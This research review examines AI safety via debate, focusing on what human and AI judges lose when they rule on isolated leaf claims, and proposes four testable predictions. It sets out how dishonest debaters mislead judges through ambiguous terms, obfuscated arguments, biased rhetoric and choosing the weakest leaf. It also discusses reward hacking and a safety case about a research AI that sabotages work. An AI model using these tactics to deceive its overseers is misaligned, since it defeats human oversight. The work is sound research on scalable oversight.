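A judge who knows that something is missing can say so or ask for more. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, found that people often don't realize they are missing information. They had 1,261 people read about a school that was running out of water and might have to merge with another. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and only one side's arguments.

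People who had read one side were as likely as the control group to rate their information as adequate, and they felt equally competent to decide. But their recommendations depended strongly on which side they had read. In the control group, 55% favored merging. That share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had read only the arguments against it.

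They were also more confident than the control group, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 65. When some of them then read the other side, their confidence fell from 71 to 67, and about a third changed their recommendation. After reading both sides, these participants favored merging about as often as the control group, so supplying the missing context helped even when it came late. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected people to keep their first view.

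The school's dilemma has no correct answer, so the experiment measures influence and confidence, not accuracy. Nobody told the participants that they were reading half the case, whereas Ought's judges presumably knew that the quotes came from a longer review, and they also saw rebuttals. Telling judges that they are seeing only part of the text may reduce the illusion. But if the illusion persists, a judge's confidence in a single step doesn't reliably show whether the step contained enough information, and judges asked to flag unclear cases will miss those in which the missing text would have changed their minds.

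## How much context debate protocols give the judge

Ought's participants had to judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest. A recursive debate also ends in a dispute over one narrow claim, but in the early protocols the judge can read the exchange that led to it. A later protocol depends more on leaf claims that people can judge in isolation.

### From a large question to a leaf claim

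*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. Training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The dispute has narrowed from the best destination to how quickly the passport can arrive. The debaters don't discuss other considerations, such as beaches, because a debater who switches to another line of argument loses. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply,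 the line they follow is evidence about all the lines they skipped.

A judge who saw only Bob's last claim could look up how long the service takes, but couldn't tell whether two weeks is soon enough or which destination the claim supports.

Other leaf claims need no context. Suppose Alice gives a wrong count of the primes below one million. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and since the total is wrong, at least one of these is wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, such as 91. The judge can check whether 91 is prime without seeing the earlier rounds.

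Irving and colleagues express the game as a formula. If *H* is the judge, *q* the question and *x*₀, *x*₁, … the statements, Alice can win when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

The formula means that Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on, until the judge rules for her. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In this formula, the judge receives the question and every statement.

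Irving and colleagues also considered a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The theoretical result still holds, much as an amateur can check a game of Go move by move for legality and then count the score. But they worried that people restricted in this way might judge less well.

### The 2020 rules

*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI, describes tests of debate with people as debaters and judges. The researchers took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

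Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the discussion elsewhere. The researchers therefore wrote rules that force the dispute to narrow:

1. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims. The position and the claims together may take up at most 250 characters.
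2. Each debater may object to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. The debater who faces an objection either concedes it, in which case it becomes part of the argument, or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

The rules don't specify who chooses the objection for the next round. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose. The debate goes to the judge when no challenged objections remain or after a fixed number of rounds.

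### What the judge reads at the end

At this last stage, which Barnes and colleagues call arbitration, the judge gets the final round and all earlier rounds in a single document. The judge should concentrate on the final round but may need the earlier ones to understand its claims. The rules therefore narrow what the judge has to decide without removing the context. For language models, this resembles re-grounding more than a separate call with only a subquestion.

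The extra reading is manageable for the judge. If two debaters each get 250 characters for arguments and 250 for objections, they write at most 1,000 characters per round. Five rounds come to about 5,000 characters, the length of a long film review in Ought's experiment.

A debate about prime numbers shows why the earlier rounds matter. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. In the next round, the debater claims that there are five up to 10, when there are four. In the last round, the debater claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10".

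That claim is true if 5 counts as between 5 and 10, because 5 and 7 are both prime. Otherwise only 7 counts and the claim is false. A judge who saw only this claim might reasonably accept it. A judge who also saw the earlier round could catch the double counting. There are three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5), so the dishonest debater can reach a total of five only by counting 5 twice. So even on the reading that makes the leaf claim true, it doesn't support the claim above it.

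The judge also knows from the instructions that exactly one debater is trying to be truthful. The judge can therefore assume that anything both debaters accept is true, and can decide the debate after catching one of them lying. This way, the judge doesn't have to weigh two whole arguments against each other.

### Short claims that change their meaning

Even the full transcript may not show what a debater meant, since 250 characters leave little room for definitions. In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

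If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement increases, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but its displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater can choose whichever meaning defends the step the opponent attacks.

The argument generally has the form "*X* is true, and *X* implies *Y*", where *X* has one reading that is true but doesn't imply *Y* and another that implies *Y* but is false. Barnes and colleagues expected this problem whenever a debate breaks a question into parts, because "breaking off a small piece of an argument and dropping the surrounding context" creates ambiguity.

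With the context restored, the honest debater can point out that a phrase meant something else two rounds earlier, and the judge can look back and check. In practice this didn't work reliably, even for concepts as familiar as volume and displacement. The judge also can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

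The researchers responded by introducing cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the point when it wrote the disputed claim. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the current dispute.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", the debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "both", the debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies disagree, the debater can show the judge the contradiction.

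A question and its answer may each be up to 200 characters long. The debater can ask about ten times and show the judge only the most useful reply, so the process adds little to the transcript. In theory, it also lets debate settle a much larger class of problems.

Cross-examination gives the judge more context by letting it see answers from a copy of the debater that has less context. The copy is like a model that answers a verification question without seeing its own draft.

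A developer can easily make such copies with AI debaters, but the researchers had to imitate them with human debaters. If a debater gave an answer that the opponent hadn't expected, the two went back to the round in question, fixed the answer, and replayed the debate from there. This relied on both debaters acting in good faith. A determined debater might also reply that the question is badly framed, and the researchers could only hope that showing such replies to the judge would be enough.

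Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* added a rule for arguments whose claims are all true but mislead in combination. Each round includes the question of which overall answer is better given the claims made so far, and the honest debater can choose to argue that question. This addresses errors that checking each claim separately misses.

### When every leaf is clear and the judge is still misled

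Debate can also fail because of obfuscated arguments rather than missing context. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater makes a long case with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of smaller ones. A fast test can prove that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but finding out which would require progress on factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. The debaters keep dividing the range and almost certainly end on a part that contains no factor. The judge understands this final claim and correctly accepts it, so the dishonest debater wins.

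The earlier rounds wouldn't help, since they don't reveal where the factor is either. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably learn to distrust this particular argument, but they found they could construct less obvious ones for all the physics questions they had studied.

Long honest arguments can also cause problems. In two that the researchers partly wrote out, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for a leaf claim was about 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to rule for the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

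### What prover-estimator debate asks of the human

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim. If the estimator knows that one of ten subclaims is false but not which, it can give each a probability of 90%. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is either will struggle to show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable.

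In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give a plain-language summary in which the human judge decides in each round whether the new probabilities are consistent with the earlier one, and in the last round whether the final claim is true. In the formal version, as revised in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem, a computation checks consistency and the human judge decides only in the last round.

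The formal version treats the human judge as a function that takes a query and returns an answer. The answer depends only on the query, so the query has to contain everything the judge needs. This makes the judge much more like a model answering in a separate call than the 2020 rules do.

Some leaf claims meet this condition easily. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debate about a large change to a program that comes down to which version of a library is running on the company's servers, which a person can check without reading the program. But the theorems define the correct answer to the original question through the human's answers to such queries. If a query leaves out a passage that would have changed the human's mind, the resulting answer doesn't count as an error under this definition, and the protocol can't correct it.

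The protocol also requires stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer above them may be wrong with probability at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two thirds of studies support a drug, ρ is 4 for the claim that most do. If ρ were 4 at every level and human rulings were wrong 1% of the time, the limit on the error rate would be 4% one level up, 16% at the next and 64% at the third. These are worst cases, and real error rates would probably be lower.

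Without stability, the protocol may reject a correct argument but doesn't reward a false one. In a comment on the summary, Barnes said that a proof isn't stable if every step must be right, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post.

An early attempt to train models this way failed to make them truthful. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator, and larger models to judge the leaf claims. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. The trained models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. This is weak evidence against the protocol. Models this small may not have been able to play the game, since the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training.

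### The assumption of good human input

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) states most explicitly what debate needs from people. It was written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. This one covers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

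One of its main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human rulings reward correct answers reliably enough over the range of queries people will have to judge. Because human time is expensive, a model would imitate the judges most of the time, so the imitation must also be accurate.

Buhl and colleagues can tolerate random mistakes, which should average out over many debates, but they worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by human biases and emotions. Missing context can also cause systematic mistakes, since asking more people wouldn't correct for a misleading quote like those in Ought's experiment.

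They also recognize that a debater might define a term one way in one subclaim and another way elsewhere, and that judges who rule only on leaf claims might not notice. They note that cross-examination prevents this but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and they hope future protocols will combine the two.

The 2026 revision of prover-estimator debate has a step that resembles cross-examination. In the last round, the prover must supply its part of the proof "with no other debate context", so its answers can't depend on the route the debate took. Mathematically, this ties the prover to one consistent proof, but it doesn't guarantee that a person reading a leaf claim in English will understand a term in the sense it had three levels up.

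Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to establish. They suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, better tools for judges, and rules that let debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge.

### Debates about something the judge cannot see

A judge can have the whole transcript and still lack the evidence the debate is about. In many experiments, researchers withhold this evidence to imitate a future in which the debaters know much more than the judge.

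Irving and colleagues ran the first such test with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the image and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time. They couldn't falsify a pixel, but the dishonest program could choose misleading ones. The judge was a model that saw only the revealed pixels. The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the percentage of images on which the honest program won.

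| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, lie can change | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Pixels chosen by two opponents were much more informative than random ones, especially when the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start. Cross-examination is meant to get the same kind of commitment from debaters.

Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest program couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. Quotes from a text similarly can't show that the text doesn't contain something.

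Later experiments replaced the image with a text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on QuALITY when the judges lacked full access to the text.

The results were better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where people debated freely, quoted evidence and interacted with the judge. Judges with limited access to the text often found the correct answer, and they did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. They gave probabilities instead of verdicts, so they could report low confidence when they learned little from a debate. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who couldn't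 see the text.

But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debates in which the judge had all the information, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. This is probably because almost any relevant quote helps a judge who lacks the text, while a judge who already has it can benefit only from better reasoning. The good results with hidden texts may therefore tell us more about how well debaters supply missing context than about whether they help a judge follow a hard argument.

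Researchers still use debates in which the judge sees only the transcript. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defends this design on the grounds that the judge must decide by the quality of the arguments. But a misleading quote can also sway such a judge, as it did some of Ought's judges.

### Recent studies with the full debate in view

Carro and colleagues hid no text from their judges. The judges were people who chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and stayed roughly unchanged with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the technology, which helps explain the low starting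 accuracy.

The 57.6% score is far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues were aiming for, although the questions were different. Confidence was a useful signal. Of everyone who had read a debate, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Language models gained less as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Both read the complete debate, so missing rounds can't explain the drop.

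A longer transcript may even discourage a judge from checking claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) had one model propose solutions to code and logic problems and another criticize them. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, it had no effect, and the judge verified claims much less often when the transcript included the critic's text. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing, since a single critique provided most of the benefit.

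The judge doesn't need everything the debaters wrote. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model offers a solution, another criticizes it and the first replies. Neither the judge nor the opposing model sees a debater's private reasoning. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that training with debate makes models exploit flaws in their reward less than ordinary training on AI feedback does.

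Judges may need the source text even as models improve. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 look for errors in answers with and without the source. A more capable judge didn't make up for the missing source. In error-free answers, the judges marked 73% to 80% of the text as wrong without the source and 25% to 57% with it.

In a larger test with human-marked errors, Gemini found 40% more of them when it had the source, but only under the more lenient of two methods for matching its criticisms to the errors. These errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer, so checking the answer for internal consistency couldn't reveal them. The judges in this study had no debaters, and an opposing debater who could quote the source might have pointed out the contradiction.

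## What the results predict for human and AI checkers in debate

None of the debate experiments above compared judges who saw only the leaf claim with judges who saw the whole debate, so nobody has measured directly what a judge loses by seeing only the leaf. The results on separate calls, claim checking and single-step arguments do support the four predictions below. These are inferences that do not appear in this form in any published source, and researchers could test each of them now.

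In theory, a judge needs to read very little of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the correct decision can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size. One debater writes out the judge's own computation step by step, the other points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that location. Most of the predictions follow from the fact that a claim in English may have several meanings, while a bit at a known location in a computation has only one.

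### Prediction 1: A judge who sees only the leaf resists framing but misreads some claims

Rhetoric elsewhere in the debate should have less effect on a checker who sees only the leaf claim, but that checker should make more mistakes when the claim's meaning depends on earlier rounds.

Judges who read a whole debate respond to its rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a bias, using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or early information that readers tend to stick to. Whether or not that side was right, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), but none of the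 four styles had a significant effect on its own.

The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. The result therefore applies to a debater that first tests its rhetoric on other judges. A debater trained to win may come to resemble this one, because training rewards whatever persuaded the judge.

In the Anthropic experiment, a user's wrong suggestion did less damage when the model answered subquestions in separate calls. A judge who sees only the leaf should also be less affected by misleading text elsewhere, because they never read it. But the judge is likely to make mistakes like those about the primes "between 5 and 10" and the film's activists, where someone can reason sensibly from the visible text and still be wrong.

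The protection may be weaker than this comparison suggests, because a debater can also frame the dispute by choosing the leaf. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest arguments often broke a problem down wrongly and then made claims that were each true. A judge who saw only one of these claims would correctly accept it and give the debate to the wrong side. A fallacy usually lies in the step between two claims, so hiding the other claims also prevents the judge from catching it.

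Researchers could test the prediction by taking one narrow disputed claim from each of the detective debates. One group would judge the claim after reading the debate, and a second group would see only the claim. The shift towards the manipulated side should nearly vanish in the second group, but that group should make more errors on claims that use a term defined elsewhere. If the shift did vanish, a study with 369 people in each group would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 650 people per group.

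### Prediction 2: Context helps most when the judge gets it with the leaf

Showing the judge the original question and the relevant source alongside the leaf claim should help more than restoring them at an earlier stage. In the pipelines that Bu and colleagues tested, restoring the problem after a bare list worked better than restoring it before. A leaf claim resembles that list, because a debater has to fit a long argument into a short text, and rereading the source doesn't let the debater fit more in.

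The comparison is imperfect because the models that wrote the lists lost information when their instructions asked for too little, whereas an honest debater wants the judge to understand and can put the crucial fact into the claim. If honest debaters usually manage this, letting them reread the source before they write the leaf might work just as well and save the judge's time. But a dishonest debater would use the rereading to write a more misleading claim.

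The pipeline results also support restoring context after it is lost, not late restoration as such. What to restore depends on where the meaning was lost. Ought's judges would have learned from the film review that the activists were adults. But a judge can't learn from a physics textbook whether a debater used "the iceberg" to include the air inside it, because only the earlier rounds contain that information. A judge may therefore need the source for some leaves and part of the transcript for others.

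An excerpt of the source may not give a checker enough context. In the arithmetic problems, supplying half of the words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. Half of a source in ordinary prose would probably help more, because prose is more redundant than an arithmetic problem, but a debater who picks the excerpt can leave out the sentence the checker needs.

Researchers could test this prediction on leaf claims from finished debates about long texts. Separate groups of judges would get the leaf alone, the leaf with the original question, the leaf with the source, or all three. A fifth group would see only a version of the leaf that the debaters had rewritten after rereading the source. The prediction would fail if the fifth group did as well as the group that got all three.

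### Prediction 3: Evidence without the debaters' conclusions works better than everything or nothing

The best evidence for this prediction comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to rate the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning, and given a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups saw different parts of this output. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

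People working without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotes were right 73.3% of the time, a significant improvement. No version that added the assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence did significantly better than no help.

Dividing the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was correct shows why. When the verdict was correct, people who saw the quotes, the reasoning and the verdict scored 86%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, people who saw all three did significantly worse than people without help. The quotes alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was correct and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

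For debate, this suggests giving the judge the passages that both sides cite, but not the debaters' verdicts or arguments. The leaf states one debater's conclusion, so the judge might first answer it rephrased as an open question. Chain-of-Verification got slightly better results with open questions than with yes-or-no questions.

The result weakened as raters gained practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotes no longer helped. Showing the complete output, including the verdict and confidence, now made raters significantly less accurate than giving them no help. Judges in debate training would soon become experienced too, and for experienced judges, hiding the conclusions still looks sensible, but supplying the evidence may add little.

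The quotes also came from an assistant that was trying to find the truth, whereas debaters select quotes to win, and Ought's experiment showed how misleading a genuine quote can be. Jain and colleagues tried a one-turn debate, in which people saw one complete output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. People were significantly less accurate than with the quotes alone. The debate neither helped when the assistant's verdict was right nor hurt when it was wrong, and the researchers think people may have ignored it.

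The evidence on AI judges is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured how often, in correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem for itself. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% of cases when it saw only the proposed answer, but in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening statement. It tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges that saw a critic did their own checking in at least 91% of cases, and hiding the critic's text would have lowered their scores.

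The critic's text combined a verdict with evidence, such as an input on which the proposed program fails. Nobody has tested the two separately. A study could give AI judges only the failing input, only the verdict, both, or neither. A matching study with people should run for several sessions, since a benefit in the first session may disappear later.

### Prediction 4: Average losses understate the risk when a dishonest debater can steer

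An experiment on separate calls measures how often the method fails on a fair sample of questions, but a dishonest debater can steer towards the leaf subquestion on which missing context is most likely to mislead the judge.

Suppose a true answer rests on ten true leaf claims. Nine are ordinary, and a checker wrongly rejects each of them 5% of the time. The tenth depends on context that the checker doesn't have, and the error rate there is 20%. These figures are invented for illustration. If the debate ends on a random leaf, the chance of error is

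0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

If a dishonest opponent chooses the leaf, the chance of an error is 20%, about three times the chance for a random leaf. A researcher who measured errors on random leaves would report 6.5%, only 1.5 points above the ordinary rate, and could easily conclude that missing context hardly matters.

Checking every leaf removes the need to choose which one to check, but errors accumulate. Suppose a correct answer passes only when all ten leaves pass, and the chance of wrongly rejecting a leaf is 5% for nine of them and 20% for the tenth. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting the answer is 1 − 0.95⁹ × 0.80, or about 50%.

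| How the true answer is judged | 10 leaves | 100 leaves, same mix |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf, chosen at random | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| One leaf, chosen by a dishonest debater | 20% | 20% |
| Every leaf must pass | 50% | 99.9% |

Debate therefore still protects true answers much better than exhaustive checking does, even against an adversary. Its error rate depends on the worst leaf and doesn't grow with the number of leaves unless a larger argument contains a worse one, which in practice it often will. If one leaf in a hundred misled the checker 60% of the time, the average error rate would hardly change, but the adversary would succeed 60% of the time.

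A dishonest debater defending a false answer also decides how to break that answer down, so it can put the false step where the checker is weakest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how such a debater can split an easy problem into subproblems that are hard or even intractable. The same freedom would let it create a leaf that depends on context where an honest breakdown would have no such leaf.

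Buhl and colleagues come close to this prediction in their safety case, which considers a system that produces harmful outputs exactly where human rulings on leaves can't catch them and assumes the worst about every remaining error. Applying this to missing context is an inference, but it affects what researchers should measure. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on two limits for each round, one on how often a check passes a false claim and one on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Each application has to supply its own limits. In the example above, a limit of 6.5% based on random leaves would be wrong if an adversary could choose the check.

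Repeating the debate may not help. Buhl and colleagues propose debating an important research paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. If a judge missed a false claim 20% of the time purely by chance, the claim would pass all three of three debates only 0.8% of the time. But if the missing context misleads the judge in the same way each time, the claim will pass all three far more often.

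All this assumes that the debater can identify which leaves mislead the judge. An untrained model may be unable to, but it has many chances to learn during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained directly on an AI judge's scores learned to exploit the judge's errors without anyone pointing them out. Its scores kept rising, while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Adding an opposing debater reduced the problem, so there is reason to hope that the opponent can also limit steering.

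Researchers could measure the effect by taking arguments with known answers and having one set of judges rule on random leaves from each. A second set would rule on leaves chosen by an adversary, a person or model whom the researchers reward for every mistake the judges make. The gap between the two error rates should be larger when judges see only the leaf than when they see the full debate. If the gap is the same size, the adversary is exploiting something other than missing context.

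### What an honest opponent can do about it

The best reply to the fourth prediction is that the judge isn't alone. An honest debater can tell the judge that "the iceberg" meant something else two rounds ago, or quote the sentence about the college graduate. If this brings the error rate on the worst leaf back to 5% whenever it succeeds, and it succeeds in a fraction *r* of debates, the overall rate is

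20% − 15% × *r*.

An honest debater who succeeds half the time lowers the rate to 12.5%. The honest debater has to succeed nine times in ten to lower it to 6.5%, the rate for the random leaf.

That requires rules that allow the correction and leave enough room to make it. Barnes and colleagues wrote out the objection that an honest debater might make about the iceberg. It takes about 220 of the 250 characters that their rules allow for all objections in a round, which leaves almost no room for others. Such explanations also didn't work reliably.

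Their rules let a debater save space by attaching a number to a piece of earlier text and then using the number in its place. The judge can trust that the number stands for exactly those words. This works like the pointers in Stuhlmüller's workspaces. It restores context with little added text if the judge can look up the reference, but it doesn't help a judge who receives only the leaf.

The formal version of prover-estimator debate leaves less room for correction because the human's answer depends only on the final query. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims. An honest debater could then refuse a leaf that makes no sense alone, but a dishonest one could also refuse a leaf that would expose it. Letting debaters add context to the leaf might be safer, but the judge would have to be able to verify the addition, since a dishonest debater could invent missing context.

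### People and models as checkers

A language model can read a long transcript and its sources in seconds, so there is less reason to leave material out to save time. A person would need about four minutes to read a debate of 5,000 characters. The original text or program behind a debate can be hundreds of times as long, and then a person has to rely on excerpts someone else selected.

Reading more of a debate doesn't always change a model's verdict. In the three pairings where debate helped AI judges in "Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models", 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether the judge saw only the opening statements or the full debate. But those judges could always see the problem and the proposed answer, so they didn't need the later rounds to understand what they were ruling on. In a recursive debate, a judge may need the middle rounds, because one of them may contain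 the definition of a crucial word.

A model that reads the full context is also exposed to any hints in it, true or false. Carro and colleagues put a true or false general belief about the topic into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions before it judged their debates. With a true belief, its accuracy was 91.4% before the debate and 93.4% after. With a false one, its accuracy was 13.1% before and 8.1% after, so reading both sides made it follow the false belief slightly more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% under a false belief, but it was still wrong about four times in five.

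Debate did help the study's human judges, many of whom also started with a false belief. This is some reason to prefer human checkers where a misleading premise is the main danger. But the comparison isn't fair, because the people already held their beliefs, whereas the researchers instructed the models to hold theirs.

People may not notice that they lack information, as Gehlbach and colleagues found in the school merger case. A person who judges an isolated leaf will therefore often feel no need to ask for more. Models aren't clearly better at this, since the AI judges of clinical notes also tended to overlook omissions.

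Adding checkers improves accuracy more reliably when the checkers are people than when they are copies of one model. In the study by Carro and colleagues, combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussion afterwards did not raise accuracy further. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 deliberated, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five models and gave them different personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Even these mixed panels can't supply a fact that none of their members has seen.

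Human and AI checkers might do best with different jobs. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's rating when it was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of human raters. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the human raters also saw the AI's quotes. In a debate, a model could read the full transcript and list the definitions, assumptions and passages that a leaf depends on, and a person could then use the list to judge the leaf. Nobody appears to have tried this. Debaters might persuade the model to leave something out of the list. If people judged only the leaves the AI was unsure about, an adversary would look for leaves on which it was confident but wrong.

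### How prompting experiments differ from debate

The experiments behind these predictions differ from a real debate in ways that could make losses in a debate larger or smaller. In most of them, the model that split the question was meant to help. The model that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested gained nothing by writing a misleading subquestion. Losses under those conditions are probably smaller than those an adversary could cause.

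In a debate, an honest debater who has read the whole argument and wants to win can object to an omission. A pipeline of separate calls has nobody who can do this, so the worst pipeline's 40.5-point loss is a poor guide to how much a debate would lose.

The researchers also needed questions with known answers so they could count errors. This favors arithmetic, trivia and short texts, where it is fairly clear which facts are needed to answer a question. On an open research question, a debater and a judge may disagree in good faith about whether some background is relevant, and there is no answer key to settle it. Context loss could be more common on such questions, and it would be harder to notice.

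The models in the Anthropic experiment and the 2026 pipelines were also old or small. A stronger model may guess missing context correctly more often, but it may also fill it in with something plausible but wrong. GPT-5.1 still did worse with separate calls than with the same subquestions in one call, so greater ability doesn't eliminate the problem.

Most of the tasks were also short. A program can easily copy a mathematics problem of a few lines into every call. Buhl and colleagues are considering research questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days to answer. The relevant source might be a large body of code and a week of experimental results, which no judge could read in ten minutes. Restoring everything at the leaf, which worked well in the pipelines, would not be possible, so somebody would have to choose what to include.
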